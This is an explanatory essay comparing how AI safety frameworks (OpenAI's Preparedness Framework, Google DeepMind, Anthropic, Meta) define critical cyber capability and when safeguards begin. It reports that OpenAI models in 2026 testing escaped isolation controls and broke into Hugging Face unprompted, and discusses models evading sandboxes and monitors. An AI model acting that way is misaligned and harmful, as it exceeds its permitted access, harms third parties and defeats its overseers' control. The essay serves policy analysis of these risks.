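# Critical cyber capability in AI safety frameworks, and whether safeguards should begin before release

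## What is a tiered safety framework?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies that build these models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous abilities a model might develop and commit the company to protective measures once a model has them. A tiered framework divides these abilities into levels and requires stricter measures at higher levels. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published them by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include measures for models in use, but only eight set conditions under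 which the company would stop developing a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers. The lower tier, High, covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. The upper tier, Critical, covers capabilities that carry a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a way of causing severe harm with no ready precedent. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model without necessarily lowering its ability, such as refusals, monitoring, isolation and limits on who gets access. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at either tier, and a Critical model must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

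Even at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, chiefly to prevent theft of the model. For cybersecurity, High also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

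In this framework, "severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that cost its victims ten billion dollars and killed nobody would not qualify. OpenAI set the bar high so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and it leaves smaller harms to its other safety measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The two documents are easy to confuse because the companion has three numbered tiers, and for cyberattacks its Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical.

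### From threat model to decision

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools available in 2021. Only three areas currently meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research).

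OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model. The threshold is a written description of what a model would have to be able to do for the threat to become real. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The cybersecurity thresholds also progress from known threats to new ones. High covers automating and scaling existing kinds of attack, while Critical covers devising novel attacks or exploiting previously unknown flaws without a person guiding the work.

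No test directly measures whether a model has crossed a threshold like this, so OpenAI uses proxies. For its automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", it sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold. Slower "deep dives" check the conclusions drawn from the automated results, and can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. Both kinds of test try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

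The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score alone does not determine the outcome.

If the model has crossed the capability threshold, OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could occur and picks safeguards for each, along with a way to check that they work. OpenAI might guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse, monitoring for suspicious requests, or limiting access to people it has reason to trust. Refusals are less useful against a misaligned model, which acts against its developer's or user's intentions without anyone asking it to. OpenAI might instead cut off that model's internet access, withhold passwords, or have another AI system review each action and block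 the dangerous ones.

The advisory group then recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's chief executive or a designee decides. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI therefore writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and makes the final decision, and its leadership appoints the advisory group's members. The framework provides for outside testers and independent experts, but largely where OpenAI thinks a case warrants them and can find them. How much the tiers constrain the company therefore depends a good deal on how candidly it applies them.

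### Flaws, exploits and hardened targets

The cybersecurity thresholds refer to software flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let someone make it do what its developers never intended. For example, a program that opens pictures might set aside memory for a picture of a certain size, then copy in the file without checking its length. An oversized file then overwrites neighbouring memory. This usually just crashes the program, but an attacker who controls exactly what gets written, and where, may be able to make the computer run the attacker's own instructions.

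An exploit is a working attack of this sort, like the specially built picture file in the example. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take far more skill than finding the flaw. When OpenAI first drew up levels for cyber capability in 2023, it left the mere discovery of flaws out of the lowest level because it reasoned that harm comes from building an exploit and using it against someone.

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The name means that they have had zero days to fix it. The usual defence against exploits is to install updates, but this gives no protection until somebody discovers the attack, because no update exists for a flaw that nobody has reported.

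A hardened target is a system whose owners have invested heavily in defending it. Modern web browsers, for example, run each page inside a sandbox, a compartment with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes control of the page still has to break out of the sandbox, typically by exploiting another flaw, so attackers combine several exploits into a chain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explains that exploits against well-defended systems are scarce and valuable, and gives the example of a "zero-click" attack on an iPhone, which works without the owner touching anything. Weaker exploits are already cheap to buy, so a model would help attackers much more by producing the scarce kind on request, which attackers of many skill levels could then use. OpenAI's thresholds therefore focus on how well defended the target is, which is a much better measure of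 the risk than the number of flaws a model finds.

### The stages of a model's life

The harm a capability can cause depends on who can use the model and which systems it has access to, and both change over the model's life.

During development, the developer trains and tests the model. Outsiders cannot send it requests, which rules out the most obvious kind of misuse, but some dangers remain. A thief could copy the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model without the developer's safeguards. An employee could misuse it. The model could also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, because training and testing often involve letting it run code and use software tools.

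Testing can itself be dangerous, because testers have to weaken a model's refusals to measure its full ability. A model may therefore be least restrained before the public has heard of it. In 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed the models to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

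Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, before or without release. Employees might have the model write software or run experiments, and it may then handle the company's own code and infrastructure. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, which would make it harder for OpenAI to track every other risk.

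External deployment, or release, gives people outside the company access to the model, including some criminals and agents of hostile states, so the risk of misuse grows sharply. The risk from the model's own conduct continues from the earlier stages, but now across far more tasks and settings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also distinguishes between malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions, and notes that the second danger exists during development as well as after release.

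OpenAI has since organised its safety work around these stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, emphasises sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale after release. A framework that applied only at release would not cover research or internal deployment.

### From four levels to two

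OpenAI's rules covered development from the start, though in a different form. The December 2023 beta used four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each category, a model got a "pre-mitigation" score for its risk without safeguards and a "post-mitigation" score for its risk with them.

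The beta used a model's post-mitigation score to decide whether OpenAI could deploy it or develop it further. Deployment required a score of medium or below, and further development required high or below. A model that scored critical for cybersecurity without safeguards could therefore still be developed if safeguards lowered its score to high, and be deployed if they lowered it to medium. If the score remained critical, OpenAI could still do work that made the model safer. OpenAI also had to strengthen its protections against theft of any model whose pre-mitigation score was high or above.

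The beta also contains a hypothetical case that looks rather prescient now, in which staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and forecast that cybersecurity risk will reach critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The forecast alone is enough for OpenAI to stop training the new model until it has safeguards that would hold the score at high. OpenAI also tightens security against anyone who might newly want to steal the model.

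Both gates still applied in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) described them in an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris. Version 2 replaced them two months later. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part in its work, and it removed persuasion from the framework. Accounts that list four tiers for OpenAI describe the beta version.

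A less visible change probably matters more. In the beta, safeguards could lower a model's tier. In Version 2, the tier depends only on what the model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests with safeguards on, a practice it later called a "flawed approach". A model that refuses every test question will score low, but that score is little evidence of whether a skilled attacker could get past the refusals in a week. Under Version 2, OpenAI can release a model that it still rates Critical, whereas the beta would have required a post-mitigation score of medium first.

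*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, credits the newer one with a more sensible structure and with taking misalignment during internal deployment seriously. It also objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that they work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force because safeguards in both tiers must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but Version 2 gives no figure for how much risk may remain. The beta's gates were crude, but they specified the score a model had to reach.

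Version 2 may soon change. In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

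## What makes a cyber capability qualitatively new?

OpenAI's written thresholds have to put "qualitatively new threat vector" into terms that testers can apply. In Version 2 of the framework, each cybersecurity threshold is only one sentence, and its meaning depends heavily on a few words.

### The High threshold

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is whatever stops attackers from doing more of what they already do, usually a shortage of skilled people. OpenAI gives two examples. A model could automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", from the break-in to the final theft or damage. Or it could automate both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which presumably means flaws that are useful in a real attack.

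The danger OpenAI describes at the High tier is that attackers could launch so many attacks of existing kinds that defenders lose ground. A model can reach High without producing an attack that would surprise a security professional.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold as vague and objects to the word "automating", because AI might make human attackers far more productive well before it replaces them. The threshold does introduce its two examples with "including by", so a model could also qualify by removing a bottleneck in some other way. But OpenAI does not specify how much of a bottleneck has to disappear, or how well defended a "reasonably" hardened target is, so it is largely up to the company whether such a model counts as High.

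### The Critical threshold

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two clauses. Under the zero-day clause, a model with suitable tools must be able, with no human help, to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels". Under the strategy clause, a model must be able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

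Some of the zero-day clause is fairly clear. OpenAI judges the model together with its tools, such as the programs that researchers use to inspect software. The exploits have to work, so crashing the target is not enough, and "real-world" rules out practice targets. "All severity levels" is less clear. Security teams grade flaws from low to critical by how much damage an attacker could do with them, and the phrase could mean that a model must succeed at every grade or only that it must not be limited to minor flaws. The ambiguity probably matters little in practice, since the most severe exploits are the hard part on either reading.

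"Many" and "critical systems" are more important, and OpenAI defines neither. "Many" could mean five products or fifty. "Critical systems" could mean power stations and hospitals, or the browsers and operating systems that nearly everything else depends on. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold, published when it placed Astra in this tier, describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The summary omits "critical". It also seems to relax the condition about human help, since someone who corrects a model twice a day is intervening without guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests used a stricter rule, under which supervising experts could not give the model any ideas or direction.

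The strategy clause does not mention zero-day exploits, so a model could meet it with familiar techniques if it devised the plan itself and the plan as a whole was new. For example, it could break into a small supplier, steal passwords there and use them to shut down a port. OpenAI does not explain how new a plan has to be. The two examples of novelty in its description of the risk are unknown flaws and new methods of command-and-control, the channel through which attackers direct the machines they have taken over. Almost every serious attack has some new element, so many models would meet the clause under a broad reading of "novel", and hardly any would under a strict one.

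### What changed after 2023

Both tiers are easier to reach than they were in the December 2023 beta.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example by more than halving the time that key tasks take | No such tier |
| High | Builds demonstration exploits for hardened targets alone, or carries out such operations from a detailed human plan | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
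| Critical: zero-day clause | Builds working exploits alone "across all software projects" | Builds working exploits alone in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical: strategy clause | Carries out novel strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal | Unchanged |

Read literally, the beta's zero-day clause was almost impossible to meet, because a single program that resisted attack would have kept a model below the threshold. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi thought the beta's Critical thresholds were too high, given that "if you get this wrong all could be lost". OpenAI partly answered this objection by changing "all" to "many" in the clause, though *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still found the new cyber threshold "extremely high". OpenAI did not fully update the accompanying risk description, which still refers to exploits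 "for all software".

The changes also reclassified some models. A model that can break into most well-defended software by itself, but not all of it, would have been High under the zero-day clause in 2023 and is now Critical. Astra may well be an example. The security firm Irregular tested it before release and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", so Astra would have had trouble meeting a standard that covered all software.

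The new wording also has no numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, note that OpenAI dropped the twofold time saving and say that the reason is unknown. They describe the figure as a sign of high risk, but it belonged to the Medium tier, and OpenAI likely dropped it because it abolished that tier.

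### "Qualitatively new" and "net new"

OpenAI uses the "net new" test to decide whether to track an area at all. This test is easy to confuse with the definition of Critical. A lower cost or a different kind of attacker can be enough to pass the "net new" test. If a gang could do for a thousand dollars what would have cost a million in 2021, the result could be net new even though every technique was old.

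OpenAI separates Critical from High by whether a capability is "qualitatively new", with "no ready precedent". This is narrower than "net new", because cheaper or more frequent attacks of a familiar kind can count as net new and still belong in High.

Jackson and colleagues criticise safety frameworks that compare each new model with the AI systems already available, because a series of small increases can make a large danger look normal. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this because it predates the current generation of AI. But OpenAI applies that baseline to cybersecurity only when choosing what to track. Its High threshold for biology includes the 2021 baseline, whereas its High threshold for cybersecurity refers only to "existing" bottlenecks. As attackers adopt AI, some of the bottlenecks of 2021 will already be gone when a later model is assessed, and it is unclear whether that model's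 ability to remove them should count towards the threshold.

### Four invented models

Applying the thresholds to some imaginary models shows where they are clear and where they aren't.

Copycat writes fraudulent emails, scans the internet for computers with outdated software and attacks them with published exploits, all at a hundredth of the usual cost. It qualifies as High if its targets count as reasonably hardened, and perhaps even if they do not, because it removes a shortage of labour. It cannot qualify as Critical, however many victims it has, because it finds no unknown flaws and follows no new strategy.

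Assistant reads code and points out likely flaws to an expert, who picks the promising ones and builds the exploits. Under the beta, it would have been Medium if it saved enough time. Under Version 2, it might be High or in no tier, because it automates discovery but not exploitation. It isn't Critical, because a human does much of the work. It would not be Critical even if five experts using it could produce as many exploits for hardened software as a fully independent model, which seems a real weakness in the threshold.

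Specialist can break into one popular, well-defended browser without help, but fails against everything else. It clearly meets the High threshold. It appears to fall short of Critical if "system" means a product, since one product is not "many" systems, but if each computer running the browser counts as a system, Specialist can break into a very large number of them. A developer would also have to ask why Specialist fails against other hardened products, because the failures might reflect the testing rather than the model.

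Generalist does the same to dozens of browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers, which makes it Critical under the zero-day clause. OpenAI does not need to show that Generalist has any new strategy or that anyone has tried to misuse the model.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

What Generalist does has a precedent of sorts, because governments already employ people to find zero-day flaws in well-defended systems and have used such flaws to cause damage. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, used four zero-day exploits in Windows to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant that had no direct internet connection. Most experts believe its makers worked for the United States and Israel.

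NotPetya did far more economic damage. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. One exploit that helped it spread was EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. Microsoft had released a fix three months earlier, so EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day. One of the costliest cyberattacks in history therefore got much of its reach from a known flaw, and its damage was still only a fraction of what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

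The catastrophes that OpenAI considered when planning Astra's safeguards also resemble past events. OpenAI lists an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system with losses in the billions. NotPetya was malware that spread by itself, Stuxnet sabotaged industrial equipment, and in 2016 thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank tried to transfer nearly a billion dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs, which mostly concerns who could carry out an attack and how easily.

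Even if the attacks are not new, the attackers may be. OpenAI's description of the risk at Critical mentions "unilateral actors", who could attack military or industrial systems by themselves. An individual with the abilities of an intelligence agency would be new. Fear of retaliation may keep states from carrying out destructive attacks, but it might not deter a lone extremist.

AI already gives less skilled attackers some of this help. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The AI scanned for targets, broke into networks and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The attacks were of known kinds, so the case mostly illustrates the danger OpenAI describes at High. At Critical, the same kind of person could attack much better defended targets.

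Whether an attack needs a human expert may matter more than what it costs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. If experts do 20 per cent of the work, each can support five times as many operations as before; at 10 per cent, ten times as many; and at 1 per cent, a hundred times as many. At zero, only computing power and the supply of targets limit the number of attacks. The human share can fall gradually, but removing the last of it has a much larger effect than any earlier reduction of the same size.

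This doesn't fully explain the line between OpenAI's High and Critical tiers, however, since a High model may also carry out whole attacks by itself, though only against reasonably hardened targets. At Critical, an attacker without a well-resourced team could carry out attacks that only such teams could previously manage. That combination is new, though it would be odd to call either the attacks or the lack of a team unprecedented.

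An attack that no person ordered is a better candidate for something unprecedented. Programs have run out of control before. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that jammed thousands of computers, apparently by mistake, but it followed instructions the student had written. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, they chose the target and worked out the route themselves. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not placed any model in the Critical tier at that point. The attack therefore came from models below the tier that OpenAI reserves for unfamiliar threats.

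### When more is worse than new

A large enough increase in ordinary attacks can do more harm than a new kind of attack. Suppose criminals carry out 10,000 ransomware attacks a year, locking victims' files and demanding payment, and each attack costs the victim $1 million. The total loss is $10 billion a year. If a High model let them carry out 30 times as many of the same kind of attack, the annual loss would rise to $300 billion, which is in the range of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

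Suppose, by contrast, that a Critical model makes possible an unprecedented attack on the world's payment systems, which would cost $500 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, compared with $290 billion in additional losses from ransomware. With these numbers, the additional expected harm from ordinary attacks is greater if a model multiplies them by more than six.

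Jackson and colleagues make a similar criticism of the industry's thresholds. They argue that developers pay too much attention to novel threats and may miss gradual changes in common attacks that eventually shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Their example of a novel threat is an AI system that takes over a fully updated and well-protected company network by itself, which they considered unlikely when they published in January 2026. By September, OpenAI had a model that it judged able to exploit many hardened systems. Their view of what is unlikely is therefore already dated, but their concern about common attacks still applies.

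OpenAI takes attack volume seriously and bases its High tier entirely on it. The dispute is about whether a new kind of attack should be the reason for additional safeguards during development.

### The case for a line by kind

One reason to treat new threats differently is that defenders already know how to respond to old ones. In the earlier example of a 30-fold increase in ransomware, if backups, software updates and police work stopped 90 per cent of the additional attacks, the extra loss would fall from $290 billion to $29 billion, less than the $50 billion expected from the attack on payment systems. The comparison depends on how well existing defences cope with more attacks of the same kind, which defenders can learn fairly quickly by watching what happens.

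An unprecedented attack has no past losses from which to estimate its risk. An insurer can estimate next year's ransomware losses from last year's claims, but the 10 per cent and the $500 billion in the example have no such basis, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI says in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new ones may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". A developer that waited for evidence of losses would act only after the first catastrophe.

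The speed of the harm also matters. Criminals need time and many successful attacks to do $300 billion of damage through ransomware, so a developer that runs the model on its own servers can notice the misuse and cut them off. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this point about models that a company can withdraw, saying that small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse. A single attack on a critical system might leave no time to respond, and it could happen during a test, before the model has any customers. This is a good reason to apply stricter rules earlier, although the argument assumes that nobody steals the model.

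OpenAI's threshold doesn't cleanly follow a difference in kind, which weakens the argument that Critical capability is qualitatively new. "Many" and "hardened" are both matters of degree. Progress towards the threshold was also fairly continuous. OpenAI's score on one capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and in August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. This sequence doesn't look like a sudden change in kind, even if the consequences of crossing the threshold are quite different from those of being just below it.

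### Probabilities instead of descriptions

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing fixed descriptions with estimates of risk. They first survey the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published and find that most use the same few elements: how skilled the attacker is, whether the model can find zero-days or devise new strategies, whether it threatens infrastructure, and how much of an attack it can carry out alone. Few of the thresholds include numbers, and most give no probabilities.

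They identify several weaknesses besides the focus on novelty. A fixed cut-off treats a model just below it as safe and one just above it as dangerous. Terms such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" can mean whatever the company decides. Many thresholds have no clear baseline, and many do not specify whether the model is working alone, with a beginner or with an expert. OpenAI's Critical threshold is clearer than most on this last point because it rules out human help. OpenAI's High threshold has nearly all of these problems.

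Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that contribute to a risk, with probabilities attached. Each factor is a node with possible states, such as "yes" and "no", whose probabilities add up to one. Arrows show which factors influence others. For a node with no incoming arrows, an analyst estimates the probability of each state directly. For other nodes, the analyst estimates these probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that influence them. When new evidence arrives about one node, a program recalculates the probabilities for the rest.

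A very small network with invented numbers shows how this works. It has three nodes:

- **Ability:** the model can build zero-day exploits for hardened systems alone. The initial probability is 20 per cent.
- **Access:** an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model within a year. The probability is 10 per cent.
- **Harm:** the attacker causes severe harm. If the attacker has access, the probability is 30 per cent with an able model and 2 per cent otherwise. Without access it is zero.

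The overall probability of severe harm is then

0.10 × (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.0076,

or about 0.8 per cent.

Now the model builds a working exploit in a test. Suppose that an able model would pass this test 90 per cent of the time and a less able one 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is able rises from 20 to 69 per cent:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.69.

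Putting this figure into the first calculation raises the estimated probability of severe harm to 2.1 per cent. If the developer had decided to accept no more than 1 per cent, it would have to act. Better safeguards that reduced the chance of unrestricted access from 10 to 4 per cent would lower the risk to about 0.9 per cent.

A real network would have many more nodes, but Jackson and colleagues suggest starting with small or medium-sized ones that address a few of the most important thresholds. Analysts would break a threshold down into measurable factors and fill in the probabilities from model tests, records of past attacks and expert opinion, giving more weight to more confident experts. They could then find out which improvement in a model would increase the risk most, or which defence would reduce it most. The method applies equally well to old and new kinds of attack. The paper's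 case study is an old kind, phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people.

The approach also partly addresses the problem of harms without precedent. Even if an attack has never happened as a whole, some of its steps will have, and analysts can estimate those separately. Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers have used Bayesian networks this way for ship collisions and cascading accidents in industrial plants, where disasters are rare and data are scarce.

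Some steps will still lack historical data, and the result can depend heavily on them. In the small network, the 30 per cent chance that an attacker with a capable model causes severe harm is a guess. If the true figure were 3 per cent, the risk after the test would be about 0.3 per cent instead of 2.1, and the developer could continue without new safeguards. Two groups of experts could easily disagree by that much. A fixed description avoids this problem because a developer can act on it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

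Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Nodes with only "yes" and "no" leave out partial successes. Analysts have to keep revising the network, including which factors are in it, as attackers and defenders change. There is little data on attacks that use AI, and the security companies that publish much of it may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. There is also no set of past catastrophes to check the results against.

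A network also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The 1 per cent limit in the example was a choice, and the people a cyberattack would harm usually have no say in it. Still, a developer using such a network would have to write the limit down, where others could dispute it.

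## Where do other developers draw the line?

OpenAI's Critical tier has no exact counterpart at the other large developers. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyber ability. Google DeepMind has one, but does not require safeguards against misuse until a model that reaches it is released. Meta defines its threshold by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe.

METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks includes Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but no Chinese company. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's companion document, has thresholds for offensive cyber operations, as well as for weapons, autonomy, loss of control and manipulation.

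The table compares the main policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| | Cyber ability that triggers the strictest requirements | What the threshold measures | When safeguards begin | What holds up development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Zero-day exploits or novel attacks against hardened targets, without human help | What the model can do | During development | Reaching Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
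| Anthropic (July 2026) | None in the main policy; a separate compliance framework covers cyber offence in tiers | Nothing for cyber; other thresholds mix ability with how people use the model | No stage set for cyber; reporting on some other risks starts at internal use | Nothing for cyber; a promise to delay some other models depends on competitors |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Enough help with a cyberattack to open a path to severe harm | How much the model could help an attacker | Protection against theft during development; protection against misuse at release | Inadequate security for the model weights |
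| Meta (April 2026) | A substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in a cyber catastrophe | How much the model contributes to an outcome in the world | Before further development or deployment | Lack of validated safeguards |

### Ability, help and outcomes

OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do by itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need for each. In cybersecurity, the concern is a model that helps someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack.

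Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios describing how somebody could cause it, and distinguishes between states and other attackers and between skilled and unskilled ones. It then identifies the abilities that would make each scenario possible. A model's rating (critical, high, or moderate and below) depends on how much it would contribute to one of these scenarios.

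These differences affect which models count as dangerous. Assistant, the hypothetical model that points out flaws to human experts, can never be Critical under OpenAI's framework, but it could reach Google DeepMind's or Meta's threshold if it helped them enough. Allowing for that possibility seems better.

Measuring how much a model helps an attacker is harder than measuring what the model can do itself. A tester can give a model a browser and see whether it breaks in, but measuring help also requires knowing what the attacker could have done without the model. Meta's tests include uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. These studies are slow, and researchers can't run them on a real attack against a power grid.

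The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose an attack on a power company takes a skilled team 100 days without AI, 20 days with the best public model and 10 days with a new one. The new model saves 90 days compared with no AI, but only 10 compared with what attackers already have. A developer might well call 90 days a substantial contribution and 10 days a minor one. If a developer always used the second comparison, Jackson and colleagues' objection that small increases add up would apply.

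When Google DeepMind judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, one factor it considers is the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. This is true of each release on its own, but two companies could each use the other's model to justify releasing theirs.

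Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids a moving baseline in at least one place, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

The same policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known biological and chemical weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophe. It gives no specific reason for leaving out cyberattacks, but presumably it doesn't think they belong in that group on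 their own.

Thresholds for cyber ability are also hard to define. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, points out that new flaws keep appearing while defenders fix old ones, so an ability that is advanced today may later be routine defensive practice. Defenders also need many of the abilities that attackers use. Both points are fair, but OpenAI faces the same difficulties and still wrote a threshold.

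Anthropic has a formal process for cyber risk, but it is in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the company's better-known policy. The framework covers cyber offence and uses tiers of ability. Anthropic produced it in response to a California law that requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

### What has to wait for release

Google DeepMind divides its protective measures into security mitigations, which stop people from stealing or altering the model weights, and deployment mitigations, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its use. When a model reaches a cyber threshold, the company requires security mitigations for further development as well as release. It can apply the security level it recommends for that threshold or decide that another level is adequate. It requires deployment mitigations "only for external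 deployment, not internal deployment or further development."

Google DeepMind has a different rule for models that speed up AI research. Once one of these reaches its threshold, the company also wants deployment mitigations for high-risk internal use. It explains that the kinds of deployment that could lead to severe harm are different for misuse and for AI research. This distinction makes sense for misuse by outsiders, who have to wait for release, whereas a model that does AI research can cause harm even if it is used only inside the company.

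But the rule treats the danger from a hacking model as coming from people. Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a deployed or stolen model. It classes attacks that a model makes on its own initiative as misalignment, which has thresholds for stealth, situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) and ability at AI research. Under these rules, a model could be very good at hacking and still need no additional safeguards for staff use, as long as it was poor at hiding its actions and at AI research. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were being tested and had no outside users.

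Google DeepMind may do more in practice than its rules require. It applies some measures throughout a model's life and, where it thinks this appropriate, before the model reaches a threshold. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer look and a response plan, though this plan may be to move the alert threshold if the company finds the model is still far from dangerous.

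The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks below the critical level. They cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not yet cybersecurity. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but criticizes its thin section on governance and its continued reliance on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

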